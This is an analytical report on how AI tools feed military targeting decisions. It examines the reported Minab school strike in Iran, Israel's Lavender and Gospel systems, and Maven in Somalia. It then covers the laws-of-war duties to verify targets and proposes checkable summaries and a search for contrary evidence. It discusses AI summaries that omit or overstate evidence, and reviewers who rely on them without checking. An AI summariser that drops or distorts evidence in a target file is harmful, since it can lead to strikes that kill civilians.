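Most of this account of events inside the military comes from anonymous descriptions of a report that the Pentagon has not released. There are fewer independent sources than articles. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* credits a Bloomberg investigation for findings that closely match the Los Angeles Times' account, and The Decoder's article summarizes earlier reporting. CNN, The New York Times and the Washington Post did their own reporting, but they may have relied on some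 of the same officials.

A US official told CNN that the investigators sent their findings to Centcom in April and that the later delay came from a need to examine failures going back years. Officials told the Los Angeles Times that the report had been nearly complete for several months. In October, sources told the Straits Times that Hegseth's advisers planned to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. On 26 November, O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had still not released it.

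The United States has not formally accepted responsibility either. It told Airwars' researchers and the public only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026), an AP report published by the Philadelphia Inquirer, found that the United States had not directly accepted blame more than 120 days after the attack. Trump said in July that old intelligence or a mistake was "possible", but doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what happened. United Nations investigators have reached a legal finding against the United States, but did not publish the US target file.

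Analysts normally assess the damage from a strike in three stages. CNN's sources also said that the first two had pointed to US responsibility within a week, but that as of early July nobody had ordered the third, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency would go through all the relevant images and intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage. Centcom had meanwhile restricted the investigators' interviews to a handful of officers, so commanders still striking Iran may not have learned what had gone wrong.

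The largest gap in the public record concerns the legal review. The public does not know whether a legal adviser reviewed the Minab file individually, as part of a batch, or months before the war. It also does not know whether the file contained an image, what year any image was from, or whether the messages about re-vetting reached the legal staff. If the adviser saw only a Revolutionary Guard facility with coordinates and a casualty estimate, the legal advice could have been sound on those facts. If the adviser saw a warning that the intelligence was years old, better search or summaries would not have prevented the failure.

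### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

The best-known claims about hurried human review come from Gaza. In November 2023 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call described the Gospel, an Israeli system that recommends buildings to attack. In April 2024 they reported on Lavender, which marks people. The reporter, Yuval Abraham, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and spoke anonymously.

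By their account, Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At one stage it marked as many as 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked several hundred of its selections by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and received permission to use its lists widely. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. Officers did not have to examine the raw intelligence behind each selection.

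The 90% figure measures precision. If the sample was representative, up to 3,700 of the 37,000 people would have had no real link to an armed group, although the military did not attack everyone on the list. The officers said that some mistakes came from shared names and nicknames, or from a phone that had once belonged to a militant. In both cases, records were matched to the wrong person, and checking whether the target is male would catch only some of these mistakes. At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours.

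The Israeli military denied to the Guardian that it uses AI to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It said Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that the target meets the definitions in international law.

The military's reply stated what its rules require, while the officers described what they had done under pressure. A rule that each target must be examined doesn't show how long anyone spent on it. But the testimony of six anonymous officers can't show what was typical across a large army either, and the researchers who ran the West Point experiment doubt the accounts of reviews lasting seconds.

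The Gospel raises more concern about the volume of targets than about their accuracy. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a system of this kind had produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 fighting, while analysts had previously produced about 50 a year. A hundred a day might still leave time for proper review if the number of analysts and lawyers had grown to match, but Kochavi's figures don't cover staffing.

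Later reports added context but did not resolve the dispute. In September 2024 Human Rights Watch concluded that Israel's digital tools relied on faulty data and rough approximations, and could increase the risk to civilians. It based this assessment on public information because outsiders could not test the tools. In December 2024 The New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike on a wide range of targets. Looser rules could have raised the civilian death toll even if all of Lavender's selections had been correct, so the toll can't be used to measure the software's accuracy.

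### Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

For the Somalia study, Shabibi (2026) examined whether civilian harm changed after Maven arrived. On 18 November 2026, Airwars published the study as *Maven's dawn*, and its partner, The Intercept, published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to Katrina Manson's reporting, Maven reached Baledogle, an airbase used by US special forces, in December 2017, when it was still a tool for labelling drone footage.

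Shabibi used Airwars' records to compare alleged US strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a blog summary of The Intercept's article. The deaths per strike were calculated from those figures.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
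| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, but strikes also more than doubled. If the death rate had stayed at 0.39 per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The greater number of strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19.

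Even the higher rate could be due to chance. About 9 of the 64 strikes (one in seven) were harmful, compared with about 31 of the 153 (one in five). If the true proportion of harmful strikes had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur in roughly one in four comparisons of this size. A single strike that kills many people can also considerably raise the average number of deaths per strike.

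Changes in the rules are a strong rival explanation for the increase in harm. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, Trump reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities". The Intercept (2020) explained that this removed the Obama-era requirement of near certainty that a strike would not harm civilians. The looser rules applied to the whole of the later period but to only about nine months of the earlier one. One would expect that change to increase harm with or without AI.

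The number of strikes had also begun to rise before Maven. The War Horse, a news site that covers the military, cites 19 strikes in 2016, also from Airwars' data. If both counts follow the same rules, roughly 45 of the 64 strikes in Shabibi's earlier period took place in 2017. In January 2018 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 US strikes in Yemen and Somalia during Trump's first year, more than triple the year before. Maven can't have started this rise, but it may have helped forces keep up or increase the pace of strikes after December 2017.

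A drone pilot and analyst who served in Somalia in 2018 said there was "almost no quality control on the vetting of the strikes", in The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*. The article describes a strike that killed Luul and her daughter Mariam in April 2018, four months after Maven's arrival. In its inquiry, the Pentagon admitted that a woman and child had died but found that the unit had followed standard procedures, according to the Pulitzer Center (2023). No public evidence establishes whether Maven had any part in the strike.

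According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* page, the Bureau originally gathered much of the information on pre-2019 strikes. The last year of Shabibi's later period may therefore reflect different methods, and more thorough recording would look like an increase in harm. An archived 2025 version of the page estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting only better-supported reports. Shabibi's minimums for just four years add up to 104, so the study must have used newer records or a broader rule for which deaths to include.

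Nobody outside the military can correct for this by separating the strikes that used Maven from those that didn't, because the number that used it is classified. The military may not be able to separate them either. After a US strike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student in 2024, a spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether particular strikes had used AI (Airwars, with The Independent, 2026). The Intercept's article acknowledges that other factors contributed to the rise in Somalia and that AI's role is close to impossible to establish.

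These objections don't undermine Shabibi's more cautious claim that there is no evidence Maven reduced harm. That claim is a useful answer to anyone who says early military AI made strikes more precise. But the same gaps would hide a modest improvement in the strikes where Maven was used, so the study can't rule one out.

One incident in *Maven's dawn* is more informative about how the technology can mislead, although it happened in Syria. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and maimed a third, who told the US broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The military rejected his claim. If his account is true, Maven correctly detected the vehicle, and the mistake was in judging what its presence meant.

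### Which failures the cases demonstrate

| Failure | Minab | Gaza | Somalia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-date record | Strong evidence | Not shown | Not shown |
| Contrary evidence in an unconnected system | Reported by officials | Not shown | Not shown |
| Record attached to the wrong person | Does not apply | Alleged by officers | Not shown |
| Search ranks a record too low to appear | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
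| Summary omits or changes evidence | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
| Staff rely on software without checking | Reported by officials | Alleged by officers, disputed by the military | Not shown |
| Too little time to check | Reported for target lists, unknown for lawyers | Alleged by officers, disputed by the military | Not shown |

The Somalia study counted deaths and did not examine target files, so it is not evidence of any of these failures. The evidence from Gaza is mainly about how people used a score. None of the three cases shows a language model's summary misleading a lawyer, so concern about summaries still rests on experiments and on reasoning about how the software works.

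In Minab, the analyst left the 2019 note in a different system, so a search of the targeting database could not have found it. A better summary of the database's records would still have described a Revolutionary Guard facility, unless someone had added a current image or searched the other system.

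## What the laws of war require reviewers to know

The US military already had a note about the changes at the Minab school, but the staff who prepared the strike worked from a different database. Whether that excuses anyone depends on how much the law requires people to find out before they attack.

The main written rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 member states. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined it, so in the war with Iran the treaty's rules apply only where they are also customary law. Customary law is the unwritten rules that states follow because they accept them as binding.

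### The duty to verify a target

Under Article 57 of the Protocol, "those who plan or decide upon an attack" must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective and has no special protection. They must also take constant care to spare civilians.

The word "feasible" limits "everything." When Britain joined the Protocol in 1998, it defined a feasible step as one that is "practicable or practically possible" in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations. The US Defense Department's Law of War Manual uses much the same definition. Staff therefore do not have to be certain, but they must take the steps that are practicable, and new tools can add to those steps. A planner could reasonably leave most of the archives unread when searching them took a week, but it is hard to call a second search for who uses Building 27 impracticable if it takes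 ten seconds.

In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the Minab strike, retired US Army lawyer Orenstein (2026) treats Article 57 as binding custom and argues that it requires, at a minimum, reasonably current data. The target was a fixed building, and unclassified satellite images showed its conversion to a school. Orenstein finds the use of years-old data hard to reconcile with doing everything feasible.

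US officials have described their obligation in slightly different words from the treaty's. In 1987 Michael Matheson, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, said the United States supported the principle of taking "all practicable precautions" to minimise incidental harm to civilians. His wording seems to require no less than the treaty's for a fixed target that staff had months to study.

The duty falls on those who plan an attack as well as those who approve it, so it begins before a lawyer receives the file. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (Voss, 2025) connects the quality of intelligence analysis to verifying targets, assessing proportionality and choosing precautions. On that view, an analyst's choice of search terms is part of complying with the law.

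### When there is doubt

If it is unclear whether a school, a home or another place normally dedicated to civilian purposes is contributing to military action, Article 52 of the Protocol requires the attacker to presume that it isn't. Article 50 contains a similar presumption for people.

The United States long resisted this rule, and the 2015 and 2016 editions of its Law of War Manual denied that customary law contained any such presumption. The July 2023 edition, which Orenstein still cited in March 2026, instead requires commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

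Neither the Protocol nor the manual attaches a percentage to doubt. Britain declared that the presumption that a person is a civilian applies only to "substantial doubt" that remains after the commander has assessed the information. On the US intelligence scale, a building rated "likely" to be a barracks has a 20% to 45% chance of being something else. A 45% chance is surely substantial doubt, but people could disagree about whether 20% is.

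If a summary has changed "likely" to "is", the lawyer sees no doubt and may never apply the presumption of civilian use. An old label can have the same effect. A building listed as a barracks doesn't look like a place normally dedicated to civilian purposes, so she may not think of the presumption, even if families have lived there for years.

### What the law promises the legal adviser

Article 82 requires states to ensure that legal advisers are available "when necessary" to advise commanders "at the appropriate level". Matheson said the United States supported this principle too, and US doctrine puts a judge advocate at each level of command. But Article 82 does not require a lawyer to approve every strike. It also does not list the documents a lawyer must receive, so a state could comply even if the commander's lawyer, however capable, saw only one page.

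Article 57 gives the lawyer a better argument for seeing the evidence. If a commander counts legal review as part of verification, the review must be able to detect factual errors, so the lawyer needs the dates of the sources and any conflicting records. If she confirms only that a Revolutionary Guard facility would be a lawful target, her legal advice is correct, but nobody has checked whether the building is such a facility.

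Orenstein writes that targeting officers, lawyers and the commander all share responsibility for verification. He concedes that a legal review based on the old classification of the Minab school would not have caught the mistake, and he blames the system more than any one person. It seems unfair to hold a lawyer responsible for verification if she is not given the means to do it, but she could still be at fault for not asking how old the evidence was.

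### How courts and states judge what a commander knew

The usual starting point is the case of Lothar Rendulic, a German general who ordered his troops to destroy homes and other property across the Norwegian province of Finnmark in late 1944. He expected Soviet forces to pursue him, but they did not. In 1948, a US military tribunal at Nuremberg acquitted him of the charge over this destruction but convicted him of other crimes. The judges accepted that, in hindsight, the destruction had not been necessary, but said they had to judge "the situation as it appeared to the defendant at the time".

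Lawyers often cite the Rendulic rule as protection for an honest mistake, but the tribunal required the commander to have reached his judgement "after giving consideration to all the factors and existing possibilities". A commander who has considered only the records that a search tool returned may not meet this condition. The case was about military necessity and the destruction of property, so it gives limited guidance on how thoroughly someone must search for information before attacking a building.

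The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted a more demanding test in its 2003 judgment against Stanislav Galić, the Bosnian Serb general whose forces shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo. For attacks on people and objects, the judges asked whether it was reasonable to believe, on the information available to the attacker, that the target was military. For proportionality, they applied the standard of a reasonably well-informed person "making reasonable use of the information available to him or her". Both tests require more than an honest belief. A commander who sincerely believes that Building 27 is a barracks has still made poor use of the information if he has the food-delivery log in front of him and does not read it.

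States have made similar declarations about the Protocol, but their wording differs in a way that matters for AI search:

| State | Information on which to judge the commander |
|---|---|
| Austria | Information "actually available" at the time |
| Germany | All information available at the time, without hindsight |
| Britain | Information from all sources "reasonably available" at the time |

The United States used "reasonably available" in a declaration it made in 2009 when it joined a treaty protocol on incendiary weapons. Under Austria's wording, a lawyer could argue that a record nobody retrieved was not actually available, whereas under the British and American wording, one could ask what a reasonable search would have found. These differences may be unintended, since the states were writing long before commanders could query their archives in plain English.

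### Records that the force held but nobody read

Suppose US forces had attacked Building 27 and killed the families inside. The food log was in the same store as the other 199 records, but it ranked below the cut-off when the analyst asked about militia activity.

The record was arguably available because the force owned it and had a tool that could have found it with little extra effort, through a more neutral question or a longer list of results. A commander who makes reasonable use of information has staff ask who lives in a building as well as which soldiers use it.

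The defence would answer that hindsight makes the right question look obvious. "Food deliveries" is an easy search term once everyone knows about the families, but before the strike the analyst had thousands of possible questions and no reason to choose that one. Courts do not expect commanders to have read every document in their files, and the defence would apply the same reasoning to a large digital archive.

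A court could decide whether the food log was reasonably available by asking which searches a careful staff would have run before the strike. "Who uses this building, and for what?" would be on almost any list, because reviewers must answer that question under Article 57. The log was reasonably available if that search would have returned it, but probably not if it ranked 150th for every sensible question. Testing this after a strike requires a copy of the evidence store and the search settings from that day, so a force that doesn't keep them may be unable to show that its search was reasonable.

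The answer is less clear if the record is in an unconnected system. The lawyer cannot search it and may not know it exists, so it seems harsh to say that she had the information. But the state chose which systems to connect. A committee that advised the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor on NATO's 1999 bombing campaign wrote that a commander "must set up an effective intelligence gathering system". A state can more easily fix a gap that its staff have known about for years than one that nobody had noticed, so it has less excuse for leaving the known gap open.

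The same committee considered the US bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Orenstein also cites as an example of outdated data. The embassy had moved in 1996, but US targeting and no-strike databases still had its old address. The committee advised against charging the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had been given wrong information by another agency. The United States still paid China $28 million for the building and another $4.5 million for the dead and injured. People working in a system whose parts are not connected may therefore escape criminal blame even when their government pays compensation.

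The argument about the unconnected 2019 note may matter little in the Minab case. Staff did not need the note if they could obtain a recent picture, since commercial images showed the play area. The school also had a website.

### Relying on a summary

Commanders have always relied on summaries, and the law has never required a general to read every report personally. No army measures how often its officers' summaries omit something important, so requiring a measured omission rate from software would hold it to a stricter standard than people. Using a quick summary may also be the best precaution available if the alternative is no review at all.

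A commander has some reason to trust a major who summarises evidence for a target review, because the major has been trained, has a record of past work and can explain why she left out a phone call. The commander has no comparable reason to trust a tool that nobody has tested on target files. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes the user of such a tool as applying the law to a representation of the situation that the user has "no means of testing". Experiments have already shown that some models overstate what they summarise, so a force can hardly claim that it had no warning.

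Even when a summary's omission rate is unknown, a lawyer can reasonably use it to decide which records to read first, because that carries little risk. Relying on it as the only evidence for a strike on a fixed building is much harder to defend, particularly if she had time to look at the sources. The 30 records on Building 27 would take her about 18 minutes at an ordinary reading speed. If staff nominated the building on Monday for a strike on Friday, it is difficult to argue that reading them was not feasible.

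At 18 minutes per target, a thousand targets require 300 hours of reading. The force could say that it had only ten lawyers and one day. Human Rights Watch argues that an attacker cannot create time pressure and then use it as an excuse. This is persuasive for buildings that will still be there next week. But it goes too far if it means that speed never matters, because a surprise opening attack can have military value and feasibility includes military considerations. A force could resolve much of the tension between speed and careful review by striking the well-checked targets first and postponing the rest.

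Testing the tool before the war is another possible precaution. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* argues that the United States falls short of Article 57 because it has no specific requirement to test whether targeting algorithms recognise protected emblems such as the red cross. The article proposes pass-or-fail tests in which a program must not recommend a strike when an emblem is present. Such tests would be useful for ambulances and aid convoys, but they would not have helped a school marked by murals and a playground, and they would not measure whether a summary leaves out a vaccination list. The argument for testing also applies to those failures, because a force that can test a tool before using it has a feasible way to learn about its errors.

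### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026 the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts created by the UN Human Rights Council, published its legal assessment. In paragraph 126, which Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) quotes in full, the mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike on the school was a US war crime, because it was an indiscriminate attack that harmed civilians. The mission noted that the United States had neither answered its requests for information nor fully disclosed the results of its own investigation.

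The passage on verification matters most for target review. According to Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex*, the mission concluded that failing to update the databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". It found that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object" and had acted recklessly. The mission also relied on public statements by US leaders that it believed gave less priority to preventing civilian harm. Those statements may explain why staff did less checking, but they are weak evidence that anyone knew of a problem with this building.

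The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the mission interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission's standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court would apply, and it cannot start a prosecution. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the missiles were aimed at the school building and had not strayed from a strike on the base next door.

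The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* reports that the mission found US forces had acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The accounts of the Pentagon's investigation describe an old label on a fixed building and do not mention a commander. If US forces did have such intelligence, staff had a recent reason to look closely at the building, which would make their failure to recognise a school harder to explain.

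The US government rejected the findings. A White House spokeswoman said only Iran had committed war crimes in the conflict, and the State Department said it gave the report no credibility. Senior officials had earlier said the United States would not "deliberately target" a school, according to Lawfare. Their denial concerns intentional killing and doesn't address whether staff did everything feasible to verify the target.

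Some lawyers critical of US conduct also found the mission's reasoning weak. The Opinio Juris article calls that reasoning unconvincing, although its author considers the attack on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that US forces committed war crimes during the conflict. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) writes that the mission could have said more to make its case.

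The word "indiscriminate" is one difficulty. The Protocol uses it for attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, or that use weapons that cannot be directed at one. A Tomahawk that hits the building its planners chose doesn't easily fit that description. The mission's supporters could answer that an attacker who has not checked what a building is has not really directed the attack at a military objective. But if every badly verified strike counted as indiscriminate, the separate duty to verify would lose much of its purpose.

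The evidence for a failure to verify is stronger than the evidence for a war crime. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) and Orenstein both criticised the verification in March. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both relied on the same New York Times report about the Pentagon's preliminary findings. But the satellite images do not depend on that report.

### Responsibility of the state, the commander and the individual

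Orenstein separates three questions that public debate often treats as one: whether the strike broke the law of war, whether it was a war crime, and whether any individual is criminally responsible. A strike can break the law of war without being a war crime or making anyone criminally responsible, mainly because these findings require different states of mind.

| Type of responsibility | Who answers for it | Mental state required |
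|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The government | No general requirement, though the rule in question may depend on what was reasonable |
| War crime under the Rome Statute | An individual | Normally intent and knowledge |
| War crime under the Galić test | An individual | Intent or recklessness |
| Command responsibility under the Rome Statute | A military commander | Knew or should have known of subordinates' crimes |
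| Dereliction of duty under US military law | A US service member | Knew or should have known of the duty, and wilfully or negligently failed in it |

A state can be responsible even if none of its soldiers committed a crime. In 2004 a claims commission held Eritrea liable for bombs that fell around a school in the Ethiopian town of Mekele. Eritrea was liable because its air force had failed to take all feasible precautions. The commission did not find that Eritrea had meant to hit civilians.

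Views differ on whether an honest mistake can break the rule on distinction. Orenstein regards distinction as an objective duty, so attacking a school breaks the rule whatever the attacker believed. He adds that, in the US view, a reasonable belief held in good faith is enough to comply. On that view, whether the state broke the rule may depend on whether staff could reasonably trust the software. Under either view, the duty to verify depends on what was feasible.

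The Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, makes it a crime for individuals to attack civilian objects intentionally. Orenstein concludes that a mistake caused by an old database entry falls well short of this. The mission reached a different result partly because it accepted recklessness as sufficient. The Galić judges had also counted recklessness, but not negligence, as wilful conduct. Orenstein and the mission therefore disagree about both the facts and the mental state that a war crime requires, and a fuller account of the strike would not settle the legal question. The United States is not a party to the Rome Statute in any case.

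Command responsibility is also difficult to establish, because prosecutors must prove that subordinates committed a crime, and they cannot do so if no subordinate had the necessary intent. Under the Statute, it is enough that a military commander should have known of the crime. This makes a case somewhat easier than Orenstein suggests. He says that a commander must have known of the violation or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it, but the Statute applies the conscious disregard test to civilian superiors.

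Orenstein wrote in March that evidence of a specific warning about the misclassification could matter. The press later reported that senior officers had received messages that the target intelligence was old and needed new vetting. Those messages were more general than such a warning, so they would support an argument about recklessness but would not show that anyone knew the building was a school.

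He considers dereliction of duty a more realistic charge, because prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended to strike a school. They would still have to trace the failure to a particular person. Orenstein says the offence covers only uniformed personnel, which could exclude a civilian analyst who left the old label in place.

AI tools can make it harder to find a person who is criminally liable for an unlawful strike. An analyst trusts the tool, the lawyer trusts the analyst and the commander trusts the lawyer. Each may have acted reasonably enough to avoid criminal liability, even though the state failed to verify the target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* questions the reported finding that the strike was a human error unrelated to the technology, because the software shapes the information people use to make decisions. Whether the error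 was human or technical hardly matters for state responsibility, because officials chose the tool and decided how to use it, and the state cannot transfer its duties under the law of war to a supplier by contract.

Knowledge of a tool's errors could greatly affect an individual's legal liability. If a test shows that a summariser omits one contrary record in five, a commander who reads the result and keeps relying on the summariser is closer to recklessness than one who has never seen a test. This could discourage forces from testing, but a court could remove much of the incentive to avoid tests by treating a deliberate decision not to test as evidence of recklessness too.

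### Whether the software needs a weapons review

The treaty basis for weapon review is Article 36 of the Protocol, which covers any new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree about whether that phrase includes software that only gathers evidence or recommends targets.

Those who read the article narrowly point out that a summary doesn't injure anyone. A person reads it, makes a decision and then uses a weapon that has had its own review. If software that informs an attack needs a weapons review, so might a map, a weather forecast or a spreadsheet. The review is also meant to determine whether the law prohibits something, and no treaty prohibits poor summaries of documents.

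The broader reading depends mainly on the word "method", which can include the way a force chooses and attacks its targets. A system that proposes a thousand targets a day may change the conduct of a war more than a new type of bomb would. Human Rights Watch refers to an "AI-enabled method of warfare" and treats the review as one way to learn how a system behaves before anyone relies on it. It also warns that a review is only as good as the testing it draws on.

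The broader reading makes most sense for tools that rank targets or estimate civilian casualties, because their output leads directly to an attack. It fits less naturally when an analyst uses a general chatbot to shorten a report, even though the chatbot could remove a sentence that would have stopped a strike. A sensible rule would depend on how the software is used. The same language model might need a review when it prepares evidence for target files but not when it drafts travel orders.

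A single review would soon be out of date. Maven's language models changed within months in 2026, and testing one model doesn't establish what its replacement leaves out. Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty, but the country reviews new weapons under its own policy, so it could review these tools without first settling what "method" means. In the meantime, the verification duty in Article 57 applies to each attack, whether or not anyone has classified the software as a means of warfare.

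## Making summaries checkable and searching for contrary evidence

A legal adviser can do part of the verification that Article 57 requires if she can trace what she reads back to its sources. The misleading summary of Building 27 gave her no way to do this. A better format would, but only for the records that the first search found. A force also needs a second search for records that the first one missed.

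### What a reviewable summary would contain

A summary that the lawyer can test needs:

- a link from each statement to the record behind it
- the date of each fact, meaning when someone observed it and not when someone last edited the entry
- the number of independent sources, so that four reports from one informant count as one
- the uncertainty, in the original analyst's terms
- a separate list of contrary evidence
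- a list of the stores that the tool did not search

In this form, the July summary of Building 27 might begin with a table:

| Statement | Date of the fact | Records | Independent sources | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militia trucks stood in the yard | Two days in March | 1–14 | One drone, two flights | Likely |
| Militia members discussed pay by phone | February to April | 15–19 | Unknown, as nobody has identified the callers | Likely |
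| Militia troops used the building | April | 20–23 | One informant, repeated by three offices | Likely |

The rest would be text:

> The contrary evidence is a call on 9 June (record 24) in which a man who was probably a soldier said his company had left its barracks in May. An analyst thinks he likely meant Building 27. No record shows the militia in the building after April, and the newest photograph is from March. The analyst asked for "militia activity at Building 27", and the tool returned 30 of the 200 records in the command's store. The tool did not search allied forces' databases or the drone video archive.

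She could read this in about a minute. Five of the six contrary records are still missing, but she can see that the evidence stops in April, that the analyst asked only about the militia, and that the tool left out 170 records. Any of these facts would justify asking for another search.

A language model could draft most of this, provided the database shows where each report came from and when someone observed each fact.

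### The sourcing rules that already exist

US intelligence analysts already work under rules that cover part of this list. The main one is Intelligence Community Directive 206, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, first issued the directive in 2007 and replaced it in January 2015, according to the list kept by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

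FAS's *DNI Issues Directives on History, Sourcing, Priorities* quotes the central duty in the 2007 version, which required analytic products to contain "consistent and structured sourcing information" for all significant reporting on which their judgements depended. The stated aim was to help readers understand the quantity and quality of the information behind a judgement. Directive 203, the source of the probability scale, adds that analysts should describe the quality and credibility of their sources. ODNI expects them to identify and address critical gaps in the information as well.

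These duties support the Building 27 summary's links, source counts and line about gaps. They give weaker support to a list of unsearched databases, because a database that a tool couldn't reach is different from a gap in what an agency knows. The agency may already hold the missing fact, as the US military did with the 2019 note about Minab.

The directive may not apply to a machine-written summary. According to *Show Your Work*, an unofficial guide by Pangea Research, the directive applies to "covered analytic products", which each agency designates in consultation with ODNI. A finished intelligence assessment would normally qualify, but a paragraph that an analyst generates for one lawyer might not, even if the lawyer relies on it more heavily.

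ODNI's *Maximizing the Utility of Analytic Products* (2017) calls for sourcing that lets readers find and retrieve the sources, but tells analysts to avoid exhaustive lists. A shorter list suits a policymaker with 20 reports to read. A target file can link to the full list, and the lawyer needs at least to know how long it is.

Federal News Network reported that a newer standard, signed in December 2024, deals with public and commercial data, including services that use AI. According to Pangea Research, it also addresses how analysts should document their use of an AI tool. The standard would cover the wedding photographs from Building 27, but it is less clear whether it would cover a language model's summary of an intercepted call, since the call is neither public nor commercial data.

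### Why links help against invention but not omission

A link lets the lawyer check a sentence in the summary, such as the one about armed guards. It can't lead the lawyer to the vaccination list, because the summary doesn't mention it.

The links may also be wrong. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) reports a test in which people checked answers from four search engines that write replies with citations. The citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported their sentence. Answers rated more fluent and useful tended to have worse citations. Those products are more than three years old and drew on the open web, so a current model working from 30 known records may do much better.

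A simple program can catch some bad links by checking whether each quotation, number and date in the summary appears in the linked record. It can also flag the armed guards, because no record mentions them. It is less likely to catch a paraphrase such as "the movement of a company", which uses words from the call but reverses their significance.

Even good links don't help if readers don't open them. The Pew Research Center (2025) studied the browsing of 900 American adults and found that users who saw an AI summary on Google clicked a link in it on about 1% of visits. Most of them probably had little at stake. A lawyer advising on a strike has much more reason to check the sources, but she may have only seven minutes per file.

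### Interfaces that leave the text in place

Another approach is to shorten the reading without removing any text. In *Interface Design to Support Legal Reading and Writing*, Swoopes, Gu and Glassman (2025) interviewed 22 legal professionals with an average of 16.5 years' experience in law and showed them three prototypes that find or rearrange existing text but never write any.

The first prototype fades less important words to grey and keeps the rest dark, so that the dark words still form grammatical sentences. A reader can skim the dark words and look at the grey ones whenever something seems odd. In the June call, "his company left the barracks in May" might stay dark while the analyst's comment fades. The lawyer could see that the software had treated the comment as less important, and could disagree.

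Swoopes and colleagues call interfaces of this kind "AI-resilient." The user must be able to notice when the software has made a choice that matters and have enough context to judge whether that choice was acceptable. An ordinary summary fails the first condition whenever it omits something, because it doesn't show the user what it left out.

The second prototype lines up similar sentences from many documents. It was built for scientific abstracts, but it could place the four human-source reports on Building 27 side by side. A shared detail or an identical mistake might then reveal that they came from one informant. The third prototype helps writers compare a draft with earlier documents, which is less relevant to target review.

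Fifteen of the 22 participants said they often or very often skim long documents, although several also considered it dangerous. Many liked the fading text because it would speed up a first reading. Three wanted to know how the software decided what to fade. One said it was "basically sparing me from doing the first reading", which is worrying because a reader who relies on it this way could miss a date if the software faded it.

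Some participants already protected themselves against bad summaries. A few used AI only after reading a document closely, to check their own understanding. Another gave the model only passages they had already found difficult, because a summary of the whole document might omit a critical detail. A legal adviser could also read source material first, starting with two or three raw records before opening the summary, which would also reduce anchoring.

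The interviews recorded participants' opinions but did not measure performance. Only the first participant tried the prototypes; the others watched a demonstration. The sample documents were computer-science papers.

### A search for reasons not to strike

The second search looks only for any reason not to attack the target, because the first search and the nominating analyst have already made the case for the strike. The results go to the lawyer as a separate list, so that no summary can blend them into the stronger-looking case for attacking.

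For Building 27, the search would start from the legal questions, each broken into several plain ones. Asking who sleeps, eats or plays there would probably bring up the food log and the drone operator's note about children. Asking whether anyone has recorded a school, a clinic or aid work should bring up the vaccination list and perhaps the playground. Asking whether the fighters have left would bring up the intercepted call again, and asking what residents have posted online might bring up the wedding.

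The software can also search the file itself for facts with no recent support, reports that might concern Building 26, and entries under a second identifier. This search should have its own record limit. If it shares a limit of 30 records with the first search, the photographs of trucks will fill that limit and the food log will be left out again.

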